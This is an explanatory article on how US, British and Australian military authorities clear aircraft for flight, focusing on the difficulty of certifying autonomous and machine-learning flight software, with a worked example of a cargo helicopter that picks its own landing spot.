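# Certifying autonomous flight in military aviation: who decides, and on what evidence

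## What does it mean to clear a military aircraft for flight?

Before a military aircraft takes off, an official of the armed service that operates it must have judged it airworthy, or fit to fly. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024), an aircraft is airworthy if, in a particular configuration, it can "safely attain, sustain, and complete flight" within approved limits. Engineers assess a specific combination of airframe, engines, software and equipment, so a new software release can require a new assessment. They assess it for stated conditions, such as a range of speeds and weights, and the approval covers only those conditions.

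Permission to fly has different names in different services. In the US Navy it is called a flight clearance, or a safety of flight certification. Engineers who are independent of the office buying the aircraft first assess it against technical criteria, and a senior official then decides whether to approve it. The official can still refuse after the assessment is finished. Some risk always remains, and someone with the authority to accept it must do so before the flight. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe certification in general as a legal assessment more than a scientific one. That seems right for aircraft too, since an official uses the engineering evidence to make a decision and takes responsibility for it.

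Nearly all of this practice developed around aircraft with a trained human in control, either in the cockpit or, for drones, at a ground station. Software that makes some of the pilot's decisions fits it poorly, partly because of what a clearance certifies.

### Three permissions

Airworthiness is one of three permissions that a military flight may need, and people easily confuse them, especially when nobody is on board. When an armed drone is waiting on a runway, an airworthiness official has already cleared it together with its control station and communications. Engineers have also assessed any missiles under its wing, but only for their weight, their drag and whether they separate cleanly from the aircraft.

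The second permission concerns the person at the controls. The Department of Defense requires anyone who operates its aircraft to hold a pilot's rating or a qualification for unmanned aircraft, and to keep up the required training and evaluation. Qualifying people is a much older practice than certifying machines, and Fisher and colleagues trace it to the craft guilds of the twelfth century. Military aviation still keeps the two practices separate and bases them on different evidence. Costello, a naval officer, wrote the dissertation *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (2020) in close contact with the Navy's clearance officials. It describes the clearance of aircraft as an engineering process for reducing risk and the qualification of pilots as largely a process of trust. A commanding officer qualifies a pilot after coming to trust that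 pilot's judgement when things go wrong.

The third permission is to use force. Commanders, the laws of war and a separate Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons determine whether the drone may fire its missiles, at what, and on whose decision. Any of the three permissions can be missing while the others are in place. A fighter cleared for flight still needs a qualified pilot, and that pilot still needs authorization to shoot.

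### Why a civil certificate is not enough

A civil regulator approves an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate, under rules that follow international standards. Those standards do not cover military aircraft, because the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty underlying international civil aviation, applies only to civil aircraft. The Convention classes aircraft used in military, customs and police services as state aircraft. The *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994), written by staff of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that oversees the treaty, concluded that an aircraft's status depends on its use. It treated registration, markings and ownership only as evidence of that use, so the same airframe can be a civil aircraft on one flight and a state aircraft on another.

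The treaty does require states to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft, and to get permission before flying one over another country. States decide for themselves how to judge whether these aircraft are safe, and they have built their own systems for doing so. Canada's Department of National Defence, in *DAOD 2015-0, Airworthiness*, gives this authority to the head of the air force. In the United States, each military department (the Army, the Navy and the Air Force) assesses and approves its own aircraft.

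A civil certificate can still save a lot of work. If an American service buys a transport that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator, has already certified, the military official may base a military approval on that certificate. The official must first decide that the certificate applies, then address any differences in configuration, flight profile, intended use and environment. An airliner design that is safe between airports may need much more evidence before it can be approved to refuel fighters at low level. The main exception to the need for a separate military assessment is a contractor's aircraft that flies for the military but operates as a civil aircraft within its civil certification.

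### Automatic and autonomous functions

In June 2021, American airworthiness officials, manufacturers and academics met for two days to work out how the Navy might certify autonomous functions. Costello and Adams (2023), in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems*, report that the group took its definitions from ASTM, an industry standards body. Under these definitions, an automatic function carries out predefined responses, while an autonomous function has authority delegated by a human to determine a new course of action where no plan exists, using what it senses of its surroundings.

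A second set of terms describes what people can do while the function runs. With a human in the loop, the function cannot complete its task unless a person acts. With a human on the loop, it can run on its own, but a person can supervise and override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

An imaginary flight helps distinguish these terms. An unmanned cargo helicopter sets out for an outpost while an operator watches from a ground station. In the cruise, it holds a constant altitude. When a gust lifts it, the autopilot measures the error and brings it back down. This is an automatic function, and an old one; the Navy's F/A-18 fighters have an altitude hold, which the Navy calls a pilot relief mode. The operator does not have to act but could take over at any moment, so the human is on the loop.

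Then the data link fails, and the helicopter turns for home along a route that planners loaded before take-off. This is still an automatic function because people made the choice in advance, though it looks like a decision from outside. The Navy's X-47, an experimental jet that in July 2013 became the first large fixed-wing drone to land on an aircraft carrier, worked this way. Members of its test team told Costello that if it lost its link, it would either fly a preplanned approach to one of three airfields, through airspace already cleared for it, or ditch in the ocean. Nobody could override it without the link, so by the ASTM definition the human was out of the loop for that part of the flight, even though the behaviour was very simple.

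The helicopter's route ends at its home pad, where someone has parked a truck. If all its functions are automatic, it follows its rule for a blocked pad, provided it has one. If it has an autonomous landing function, it scans the field next to the pad, rules out the part that is too steep, and lands at a spot that no person picked. Helicopter pilots routinely choose their own landing spots, in places ranging from an open field beside a highway to a gap between buildings.

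The same aircraft was therefore automatic for most of the flight and autonomous for perhaps two minutes, so the label describes a function more than an aircraft. Fisher and colleagues make a related distinction between the level of autonomy (how far a system can operate without people) and its scope (how many things it does that way). The helicopter has a high level of autonomy over a narrow scope. Fisher and colleagues also define an autonomous system as one without human supervision, whereas Costello and Adams allow for a person who watches an autonomous function and can override it. The Costello and Adams definition is more useful for certification, because an official who doubts an autonomous function can ask for this kind of supervision, called a human on the loop, as a precaution. The Navy's MQ-4C surveillance drone and MQ-8 unmanned helicopter already have it, although both count as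 automatic because they follow preplanned routes.

The line between automatic and autonomous is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A helicopter that goes to the nearest empty pad on a list of twenty is presumably automatic. If engineers replace the list with a rule that scores every square metre of a field for slope and obstacles, they have still, in a sense, written down the response in advance, but nobody has planned where the helicopter will land. Most specialists would call this second helicopter autonomous.

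The same phrases about loops mean something else in the debate over autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons classifies them mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is, and hardly considers flying (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. A person can therefore be in the loop for the shooting and, at most, on the loop for the flying. These definitions may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according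 to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

### What "non-deterministic" means here

Certification engineers also classify software by whether they can predict its behaviour. Costello defines deterministic behaviour as known behaviour under known input conditions, and compares it to a chain of "if, then, else" rules. Non-deterministic behaviour is behaviour that nobody can determine exactly from the input conditions. Costello argues that an aircraft without a pilot will need some non-deterministic behaviour, because no designer can foresee every situation it will meet.

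Computer scientists use "deterministic" more narrowly, to describe a program that always produces the same output from the same input and starting state. Many neural networks meet this definition. Training sets a long list of numbers, called weights, and if nobody changes them afterwards, the network is a fixed formula, y = f(x; w), where x is the camera image, w the weights and y the answer. The same image then always produces the same answer, apart from small rounding differences on some processors.

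Predicting the neural network's answer is much harder. An altitude hold works from a few numbers, such as the height error and the rate of climb. Engineers can test it across the whole range of those numbers and make a good argument that nothing strange happens between the test points. A modest camera with 640 by 480 pixels and 256 shades of grey can produce 256^307,200 different images, roughly a 1 followed by 740,000 zeros. Most of those are meaningless noise, but a helicopter might still see far too many different images to test, and it will almost never see the same one twice. Engineers also can't tell by reading the network's weights what it will do with the next image, and two images that look alike to a person may get different answers.

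Costello and Adams describe functions that use artificial intelligence and machine learning as non-deterministic, which they define to include both having several possible outputs for one input and behaving in ways that nobody can predict exactly from the inputs. A fixed network has only the second property. The first applies to other software, such as a route planner that draws random samples, or a network that keeps learning in flight and so may give a different output for the same image next month. Engineers can reproduce a fixed network's mistake by replaying the recorded images, but if a network keeps learning, last month's test results describe an earlier version of it. In the certification literature, it is probably safest to read "non-deterministic" as "not predictable by the people who have to sign the clearance".

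A function can also be autonomous without being unpredictable, or the reverse. The landing rule that scores every square metre of a field may be strictly deterministic. The worked example at the 2021 meeting was an unmanned aircraft refuelling from a tanker. A neural network finds the drogue, the basket at the end of the tanker's hose, and passes its position to conventional control software. The participants treated this as an autonomous function, but one could argue that it is closer to an automatic function with an unpredictable sensor, since the network never chooses what the aircraft should do.

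### The pilot inside the clearance

According to Costello, the Navy certifies that a qualified pilot using the aircraft can safely accomplish its mission. The pilot remains responsible even when the autopilot flies nearly the whole flight.

Whether an aircraft system is acceptably safe can depend partly on the experience of the pilot supervising it, as automatic landing on aircraft carriers shows. The Navy has equipment that can land a jet on the deck with no control inputs from the cockpit, but the pilot must still guard the controls during the approach and take over if something seems wrong. Except in extreme cases, the Navy reserves this mode for aviators who have completed at least one six-month deployment at sea, on the reasoning that a newer pilot may not recognise an approach that is going bad.

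Department of Defense policy requires that the aircrew receive an operator's manual before the flight, covering the aircraft's limits, normal procedures and emergency procedures. Even this document depends on a person, because a limit protects the aircraft only if someone reads it, remembers it and notices when the aircraft is getting close to it.

Moving the pilot to the ground did not change this much. Officials clear large drones such as the Predator and the Global Hawk on the understanding that they have qualified operators. The X-47 team simplified certification in a similar way, by programming every emergency procedure in advance and letting people override the computer while the link held. The resulting certification covered only the demonstration.

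One possible approach is to leave out the mission and certify only that the aircraft is unlikely to hurt anyone. The Department of Defense already recognizes that risks to aircrew may not apply to an unmanned aircraft, though officials must still identify and accept the risks to people on the ground, property and the environment. This approach may well be enough for a light drone over an empty test range, where a bad decision would wreck only the drone. It helps much less with a helicopter landing among Marines or a jet approaching a carrier, because keeping people safe then depends on judgements the pilot used to make, such as whether the landing spot is clear or the approach has gone wrong.

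The Navy's wording refers to a qualified pilot, which those aircraft don't have. Someone would instead have to certify that the software can safely accomplish the mission, and when Costello wrote in 2020, the Navy had no approved method for doing so.

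## Who decides that a naval aircraft may fly?

If the Navy ever clears software to do a pilot's job, Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), at Patuxent River in Maryland, will sign the approval. NAVAIR develops, buys and supports aircraft for the Navy and the Marine Corps, and its commander is the airworthiness authority for both.

### The chain of authority

The Secretary of the Navy, whose department includes the Marine Corps, assigns responsibilities in an instruction, SECNAVINST 5400.15. The Department of the Navy (2021) issued the current edition in January 2021. According to Inside Defense, it covers the duties of the acquisition chief, the programme executives and the heads of the systems commands, including NAVAIR. NAVAIR's *Non-POR UAS Brief* (2023), a guide for units that want to fly drones, traces the NAVAIR commander's authority over airworthiness, engineering and cyber safety to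 the previous edition of this instruction.

The commander, a vice admiral, delegates the daily work of clearing aircraft to the Airworthiness and CYBERSAFE Office, long known by its code, AIR-4.0P. *Susan DeGuzman*, a 2024 conference biography from TechConnect World, describes the office's director as the delegated certification authority for all Navy and Marine Corps aircraft. The office relies on technical area experts, engineers who each have authority over one discipline, such as flight controls or software.

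The rules have changed since Costello studied them. NAVAIR (2016) set out the procedure in a manual, M-13034.1, alongside a policy instruction, NAVAIRINST 13034.1F. On June 1, 2022, a new edition of the instruction, 13034.1G, replaced both, according to a summary by HigherGov (2022), a database of government contracts. 13034.1G appears to be the latest edition. The 2023 brief describes much the same procedure as the 2016 manual. NAVAIR's *Flight Clearance Policy for Air Vehicles and Aircraft Systems* (2004) already applied to unmanned aircraft.

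### One request from start to finish

Suppose the Navy wants to test the imaginary cargo helicopter that picks its own landing spot. The request for clearance starts with the programme office, the team that manages the purchase and upkeep of that type of aircraft. Its lead engineer, whom the Navy calls the class desk, coordinates the request. Under the 2016 manual, a helicopter needs a clearance before its rotors turn, and a jet needs one before it taxis fast enough that it might leave the ground.

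The team first specifies the configuration, including the exact software and, for an unmanned aircraft, any special launch gear. It also states the envelope, or range of flying conditions, it wants. Engineers from NAVAIR's test and design departments work out the limits for that configuration, and the technical area experts approve them.

The team and the experts from each discipline then negotiate and write down what engineering data the experts need before they can be confident in the aircraft. The manual allows some departure from this agreement later, because nobody knows every characteristic of a new system in advance. Reaching the agreement may well be the hardest step for software that behaves unpredictably, since both sides have to decide what evidence would be enough before anyone has seen the results.

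Certification engineers call each piece of evidence an artifact. According to Costello, an artifact can be as simple as one expert's opinion or as complicated as a detailed engineering analysis, and is often a large body of data on how a system performs. Experts review the artifacts in their own disciplines, and each must sign before the clearance can go ahead. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, by Costello and Xu, describes how the office then combines these reviews into one clearance for the whole aircraft. Where serious risks remain, the people who will fly the aircraft must also agree to those risks being accepted.

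An official in the airworthiness office does the final review and releases the clearance. The 2016 manual also let the office authorize agents elsewhere, including test airworthiness agents, who could release interim clearances for test flights. The office itself would probably handle a first clearance for software acting as pilot.

The document is short. An interim clearance is a naval message of seven paragraphs, addressed to the commands that may use it. For the helicopter, it would give:

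1. the aircraft and the purpose of the clearance
2. the configuration and load that the experts assessed
3. the limits
4. procedures, warnings, cautions and notes
5. the expiry date
6. the people to contact
7. other remarks, such as any unusual risks that someone has accepted

Under the 2016 manual, a clearance does not authorize anyone to operate the aircraft, assign a crew or approve the test itself. It also does not guarantee that a modification will perform its intended function. That exclusion makes sense for a new radar, because the experts only need to know that it won't endanger the aircraft, and a radar can be safe to carry even if it doesn't work. The exclusion makes much less sense for landing software, whose intended function is to find a spot where the helicopter won't hit anything, because the experts could not judge whether that software is safe without judging whether it works.

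### Interim and permanent clearances

The experts want flight data before they approve wide limits for a new aircraft, but the test pilots need a clearance before they can fly to collect that data. The office can therefore issue an interim clearance for a narrow set of conditions in a controlled test, look at the results, and then approve a wider set. It can apply technical standards selectively to an aircraft that will fly only in such tests. Each interim clearance ends on a set date or when a stated condition occurs.

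The fleet can use interim clearances too, for example to fly with equipment that the standard manuals don't yet cover. If engineers find a problem in an aircraft already in service, the office can also issue an interim clearance that tightens the aircraft's limits until they have a fix. When several clearances apply to the same aircraft, the crew must obey the strictest limits.

A permanent clearance usually takes the form of the aircraft's operating manual, NATOPS, and a companion volume on its weapons and mission systems. Once testing is complete, the class desk moves the relevant material from the interim clearances into these books. The Navy's standing permission to fly an aircraft is therefore a set of instructions for its crew, including the training they need. If software flies the aircraft, someone will have to decide which of those instructions belong in the code and how an expert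 would check that the code contains them.

### The eight disciplines

Costello discussed a limited version of this problem with naval airworthiness officials. They considered a large helicopter, about the size of the Marines' H-1, that would choose its own landing spot in an unprepared area. The initial discussions produced a list of eight disciplines whose experts would have to sign off. Costello only names the disciplines, but the ordinary work of each suggests what its experts would want to know about software acting as pilot.

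| Discipline | Ordinary concern | Likely question about the landing software |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards, their likelihood and their severity | How often will it choose a spot where someone gets hurt, and what supports that estimate? |
| Software engineering | Whether the code meets its requirements | What exactly is the requirement for a good landing spot, and how much of it can tests cover? |
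| Flying qualities | How well a pilot can control the aircraft | Which standards still apply when no pilot is handling the controls? |
| Flight controls | The system that turns commands into movement | What happens if the software asks for a manoeuvre that the helicopter can't safely fly? |
| Avionics systems engineering | How the electronic systems work together | What does the software do when its laser scanner and its map disagree? |
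| Core avionics | Basic equipment, such as navigation and radios | How far can the position data degrade before the software should give up the landing? |
| Human systems interaction | What people can see, understand and do in time | Can an operator recognise a bad choice early enough to stop it? |
| Class desk | The aircraft as a whole | Do the other seven reviews describe the same helicopter, with the same software and limits? |

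The software engineer would also have to decide how critical the code is. The 2016 manual classed software as safety-critical, the top level, if it directly controls how the aircraft flies, or if it supplies vital flight data and no backup is immediately available. Landing software arguably belongs a level lower if it only passes a chosen spot to an ordinary flight control computer and another system can take over at once. Without such a backup, it probably belongs in the top level. The software would also be a poor candidate for the Navy's "green box" clearance, which lets a test team change software versions without asking again. The office generally reserves those clearances for software that can't affect airworthiness.

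None of the eight experts is responsible for judging whether a pilot's decisions are good. System safety comes closest, but it deals more with the consequences of bad decisions than with judgement itself. For crewed helicopters, the squadron's commanding officer assesses the pilot's judgement. All eight experts could therefore do their jobs well without anyone asking whether the software chooses landing spots as sensibly as a qualified pilot. Costello's proposed method tries to close this gap by having the officers who qualify pilots help write the requirements.

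### The people who want the aircraft, test it and fly it

The programme office wants its aircraft in service and is under pressure to deliver it quickly. In April 2026 NAVAIR's commander, Vice Admiral John Dougherty, told an industry audience, "We have got to go quicker", according to Seapower's *Addressing Challenges Ahead* (2026). At the time, the Navy was moving its programmes under new portfolio executives, who trade off cost, schedule and performance, giving clear priority to speed.

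Test squadrons produce much of the evidence. In developmental testing, graduates of military test pilot schools check the aircraft against its specification under controlled conditions. A typical requirement might be to reach 1.4 times the speed of sound in level flight at 10,000 feet. In operational testing, pilots with fleet experience, typically about seven years into their service, try to use the aircraft for its real mission. Costello notes that an aircraft can pass the developmental tests and fail the operational ones. Neither group of pilots decides whether to clear the aircraft for the fleet.

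The fleet provides the crews and decides, day by day, whether a mission is worth the risk. A squadron can decline to fly a cleared aircraft, but it can't exceed the limits because a mission seems important. An earlier edition of the instruction stated explicitly that NAVAIR managed programme, operational and flight-test risks separately from airworthiness.

The clearance office is supposed to be independent of all of them. The Department of Defense requires an airworthiness organization to be "sufficiently independent of any acquisition program and operational influence" to make objective assessments. It also requires the airworthiness authority to be a general, an admiral or a senior civilian of equivalent rank, who can presumably refuse clearance to a powerful programme more easily.

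This independence has limits. The programme offices, test engineers and clearance office all belong to NAVAIR. The class desk, one of the eight signatories on Costello's list, is an engineer in the programme office. The programme also generally pays for the facilitator who moves the draft clearance from expert to expert. These ties do not mean that the reviews are biased, and an expert who never spoke to the programme would probably understand the aircraft badly. The main protection is each expert's personal authority to withhold a signature, which depends on the expert's willingness to use it.

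### The lighter route for small drones

The Navy asks for less evidence for a small drone than for a helicopter because the drone can do less damage. The American military sorts drones into five groups by weight, altitude and speed. Group 1 covers drones up to 20 pounds, and Group 2 covers those from 21 to 55 pounds.

NAVAIR also sorts drone clearances into three categories by how often it expects to lose the aircraft. Category 1 has a target of at most one loss in 100,000 flight hours, and its drones may fly over populated areas without restriction. Category 2 has a target of at most one loss in 10,000 hours, and its drones must stay away from densely populated areas. Category 3 covers drones with a worse or unknown loss rate, often because they were not designed to accepted aviation standards. These drones may fly only over empty or sparsely populated areas, and not deliberately over people.

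For Category 3, the office assumes that the drone will crash. The experts concentrate on where it could come down and whom it could hit, and the owner or sponsor signs a letter acknowledging that the drone has a higher probability of loss. A unit that wants a clearance for a particular drone also supplies its operating manuals, a description of the planned flights, and answers to questions about lost control and mid-air collisions. NAVAIR estimated in 2023 that the process would take roughly six to nine weeks, including up to three weeks to receive the customer's money.

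Many units can skip most of this because NAVAIR has issued group clearances that cover common drones up to 55 pounds. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California work under two such interim clearances. The school's *Unmanned and Autonomous Aerial Systems Research* page lists five steps for a prospective operator: check that a clearance covers the drone, add it to the school's inventory, pass a medical exam, take a four-hour course, and acknowledge the training rules. Some laboratories have a more flexible clearance that lets them add certain new drones to their approved list without involving NAVAIR. Arming a Category 3 drone, however, requires an in-depth engineering review and the approval of a one-star officer.

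In July 2025 the Secretary of Defense went further in the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), directing the military departments to exempt Group 1 and 2 drones from airworthiness requirements, "with few exceptions". He also allowed Navy captains, Marine colonels and their equivalents to test small, non-lethal autonomous drones in controlled environments, in coordination with the base commander.

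Four months later, the clearances were still in place. The Marine Corps' *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy* (2025) put the memorandum into effect but still required Marines to fly both groups in accordance with NAVAIR's current clearance. Perhaps the group clearances had already become so undemanding that there was little to gain by dropping them. The requirements for larger drones did not change.

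### Are the officials averse to risk?

Costello describes military certification officials as normally risk-averse and suggests that those near the end of their careers may trust autonomy less than academic researchers do, though the latter is an assumption and not a finding. The 2025 drone memorandum criticizes the bureaucracy more broadly for "instinctive risk-aversion" but offers no evidence about airworthiness offices in particular.

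Fear of blame does give officials an incentive to refuse clearance too often. If a helicopter crashes after an official clears it, investigators will find the official's name on the clearance. If the official refuses, other people bear the consequences: the programme runs late, or a crew drives supplies down a dangerous road because the helicopter isn't available. Nobody is likely to trace those consequences back to the refusal.

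But the procedure allows a lot of risk. The office clears Category 3 drones without knowing how often they will crash. Under the 2016 manual, it could also clear an aircraft whose airworthiness was still in question, as long as the danger to people was acceptable and the remaining risks were recorded. It used this kind of clearance mainly for research flights, some drones and some contractors' aircraft, and left the decision to fly to the operators. Under Department of Defense policy, airworthiness authorities must also give commanders a way to carry out missions when there is no time for a full assessment. The officials seem fairly relaxed about losing an aircraft, but much less so about a danger to people that nobody has managed to estimate.

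For software acting as pilot, that caution seems reasonable. An official who clears the wrong software may put the same flaw into every helicopter that carries it, including those flown by squadrons that never saw the tests, whereas a commanding officer who trusts the wrong pilot has misjudged only one person. Costello reports that most proposed methods for certifying autonomy rely heavily on simulation, and argues that simulation alone won't satisfy the officials. The officials have a point, because a simulator contains only the hazards its designers thought to include.

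The number of requests the office refuses, and the time it takes over difficult ones, would be better evidence of its attitude than any of these arguments, but NAVAIR does not seem to publish these figures. Costello also attributes the lack of a clearance mainly to the state of the technology rather than to risk aversion. In 2020, no autonomous system was mature enough to need a clearance, so officials had not yet had to decide.

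## Who decides in other services and other countries?

If the US Air Force, the US Army, Britain or Australia bought the cargo helicopter that picks its own landing spot, each would assess it with its own officials and rules. Those officials differ in how independent they are of the programme buying the aircraft, and in how much guidance they have on software that learns.

| | Who decides | Distance from the programme | Document | Autonomy and machine learning |
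|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | The Technical Airworthiness Authority, a senior engineer, or a delegate | Independent engineering office, but acquisition officials accept serious design risks | Military Type Certificate or Military Flight Release | A short advisory from 2022 |
| US Army | The Army's aviation engineers | Same Pentagon rule on independence as the other services | Airworthiness Release | No specific criteria |
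| Britain | The Military Aviation Authority sets the category; a senior officer owns the risk | Separate regulator | Release to Service or Military Permit to Fly for larger drones | Guidance from October 2025 |
| Australia | The Defence Aviation Safety Authority certifies large drones; service chiefs authorize the flying | Separate regulator for all the services | Military Type Certificate or an operating permit | Design requirements include aircraft that fly autonomously |

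### The US Air Force

The general who runs Air Force Materiel Command has overall authority. Under the current directive, the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025), that general appoints a Technical Airworthiness Authority to lead the engineers and issue approvals. The post has gone to the director of engineering at the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which also houses many of the programme offices. The Navy's arrangement at NAVAIR is much the same.

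The US Air Force issues two kinds of approval. The Military Type Certificate is the standing approval of a design, and programmes work towards it through years of testing. The Military Flight Release covers flights of designs without one. The Air Force's *Military Flight Release (MFR)* (2011) introduced this release to replace three separate documents for experimental, restricted and special flights. The release records much the same information as a Navy interim clearance. The technical authority can delegate the power to sign it. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) authorizes flights of its own research aircraft under such a delegation, and the Air Force Test Center now lets its chief engineers release modifications that meet the standard criteria.

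The engineers assess the risks, but other people accept the most serious ones. Programmes used to seek formal acceptance of their high risks several times during testing. Under a memorandum from the Department of the Air Force (2024), the acquisition chain now accepts the risks inherent in the design once, before the first flight. For the largest programmes, the Air Force's acquisition chief does so personally. The engineers keep assessing the aircraft during the tests, but their updates are "meant to inform, rather than interrupt, the test campaign". The acquisition chief must be told of any new high risk immediately. For experiments, the laboratory or test centre that does the flying also assesses, accepts and approves the risk.

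The same memorandum credits a partial version of the changes with a 77% improvement in software update timelines for the T-7A, a training jet. But the changes also weaken the independence that the rules require, because the engineer who judges the risk has less say over whether the tests continue. People know least about an aircraft before its first flight. That matters more for a neural network than for a wing, because engineers can calculate a good deal about a wing in advance.

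The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), a two-page advisory, directly addresses learning software. It warns that neural networks and similar software typically fail to meet some of the software expectations in MIL-HDBK-516C, the handbook of airworthiness criteria that the American services share. It says that programmes using such software for safety-critical functions may need a special architecture and criteria tailored to the aircraft, and should talk to the airworthiness engineers early. The advisory contains no tailored criteria, so a programme manager whose software doesn't meet the usual ones has to negotiate replacements. The consulting firm Dayton Aerospace still includes the advisory among the current documents in its *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library*, alongside a June 2025 edition of the main airworthiness instruction.

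### The US Army

The US Army's airworthiness regulation is AR 70-62, *Airworthiness Qualification of Aircraft Systems*. The 2016 edition, which appears to be the one in force, covers aircraft with and without crews. The 2007 edition added unmanned aircraft throughout the process.

The Army calls its approval an Airworthiness Release, and even small drones can need one. The manufacturer Lumenier (2025) announced that the Army's Aviation Engineering Directorate had issued releases for four of the company's unmanned aircraft, qualifying them for use in Army aviation units.

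Costello and Adams reviewed the Army, Navy and Air Force rules and found procedures for certifying aircraft but no specific criteria for autonomous ones. The newer policies, the Department of Defense instruction of December 2024 and the Air Force directive of April 2025, do not mention autonomy or machine learning.

### Britain

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) regulates British military flying. It is part of the Ministry of Defence but separate from the teams that buy aircraft. For a large drone, an engineer called the Type Airworthiness Authority prepares the technical case. A senior officer responsible for the flying, usually called the duty holder, must endorse the case and answers for the risk to life. The MAA then decides how much regulation the drone needs. All three have to agree, and the MAA is the only one with no stake in the programme.

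British rules define autonomy differently from the ASTM standard that the American group adopted. The Military Aviation Authority's *Uncrewed Air Systems Categorization* defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, leaving aside emergency procedures. Under this definition, a helicopter that follows a fixed route with no means of override is operating autonomously, but one that chooses its own landing spot is not if an operator can override it. The British definition is easier to apply because an inspector can check whether an override exists. However, it doesn't address whether anyone could have predicted the aircraft's choice, which is what worries a certifying engineer most.

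Britain's guidance on machine learning is the most detailed of the four. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024) called the technology inherently non-deterministic and promised specific standards in due course. In October 2025 the regulator replaced that notice with *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). The new notice treats AI as conceptually like any other way of developing a system, in that the result needs enough evidence, of the right kinds, for the risk involved. The particular difficulty is writing detailed requirements for a learned component and checking that it meets them.

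The advice for early applications is to train models on large, high-quality labelled datasets and then freeze them, so that the aircraft flies with a fixed model in a defined set of conditions. Designers should make the learned component less critical where they can, for example by adding a conventionally built monitor that limits what the whole system can do. Where AI replaces a human decision, the developer should ask whether the existing performance target still makes sense, and may then aim to do at least as well overall. Systems that keep adapting in flight would bring "significant certification challenges".

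The notice also allows developers who cannot show compliance because no suitable standard exists to rely on the aircraft's safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough, supported by trials, tests and analysis. They must then monitor the aircraft in service for evidence that the argument was wrong. The MAA accepts that nobody can test such software in all foreseeable conditions, and expects developers to assume that it will sometimes behave strangely.

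The promised standards have not followed. The Military Aviation Authority (2026) plans in its work programme to issue advisory guidance on AI and autonomy instead of specific regulation, in line with the civil regulators. There is also pressure for lighter rules. In February 2026 the government opened the Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence*, in which companies were asked how the rules had constrained them and what they most wanted changed.

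### Australia, Europe and NATO

Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority certifies the largest drones, and under its *Certified Category UAS* they must be as safe as crewed aircraft. The head of the service that flies them remains responsible for operating them safely, whether or not the authority has issued an approval.

Australia rewrote its drone rules in 2026, and its officials gave two different reasons. In the Defence Aviation Safety Authority's *Notice of Proposed Amendment for DASR Change Proposal 2024-003* (2025), which sought comment on a draft, they said Defence had too little regulation to manage the hazards. The Authority's *DASR Amendment Record* for the final version says the old rules did not support investment and "speed to capability". Both reasons could be true, since vague rules can cause delays as well as safety risks. The new rules took effect with the July 30,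 2026 release, and units were given time to adjust.

European countries share a template, the European Military Airworthiness Requirements, which the European Defence Agency coordinates. It follows the structure of the European Union's civil rules but has no legal force by itself. National authorities write it into their own regulations and sign their own approvals. Britain is outside the EU, but the MAA's programme for 2026–27 still includes checking recent amendments to the template's part on design and certification.

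NATO publishes technical standards that officials can use to assess a design, but it does not sign the approval. STANAG 4671 covers fixed-wing drones, STANAG 4702 covers rotorcraft, and STANAG 4703 and 4746 cover light drones. According to Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority, STANAG 4671 derives from the European civil code for small aeroplanes, and NATO's military authorities have accepted it with some reservations. Australia accepts it for fixed-wing drones only with its own extra requirements. The Australian design chapter applies to both remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft, so a large drone must meet the ordinary design code even if it flies autonomously.

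### Why a small drone needs less evidence

Like the Navy, all these authorities ask for less evidence when a crash would do less harm. A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. The number of people a drone hits per flight hour is about

crashes per hour × area each crash endangers × people per unit of area.

Suppose a small drone crashes once in 1,000 hours and endangers 10 square metres each time. Over land with five people per square kilometre, the upper end of what the Australian draft calls remote, it would hit someone about once in 20 million hours. Over a suburb with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it would hit someone about once in 20,000 hours. A large aircraft that endangers 1,000 square metres could crash only once in 100 million hours over the same suburb to be as safe as the small drone over remote land. These figures are illustrative and ignore the protection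 that buildings give. A few thousand hours of flying could show that the small drone meets its crash rate, but no flight-test programme could show that for the large aircraft, so its owner needs evidence about the design itself.

Britain applies this reasoning by sorting drones into categories. The Open category is for drones under 25 kilograms that stay in sight of the pilot and below 120 metres. The Specific category has a lower tier for drones under 25 kilograms that fly up to two kilometres away in reserved airspace, and an upper tier for any weight or distance. The Certified category is for drones too dangerous to fly without full certification, including any that carry people. For the Open category and the lower Specific tier, the unit mainly needs a safety checklist, the manufacturer's manual and some assurance about the software. For the upper Specific tier and the Certified category,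 it generally also needs a certificate of design, agreed safety targets, a safety case, and approved design and maintenance organizations. The Military Aviation Authority's *Replacement of the Letter of Endorsed Categorisation model* (2026) further simplified the process for the smaller drones, whose operators now get an identification instead of a letter from the regulator for each case.

The US Air Force bulletin *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Airworthiness (AW)* (2020) allows a simplified assessment for drones in Groups 1 to 3, which weigh up to 1,320 pounds. A heavier drone also qualifies if replacing it would cost less than $1 million and it will fly only in tests. The technical authority decides what more that drone needs before combat. A drone not designed to return counts as a guided munition, and the bulletin doesn't apply to it. Giving the same airframe a way to land could therefore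 bring it under the airworthiness rules.

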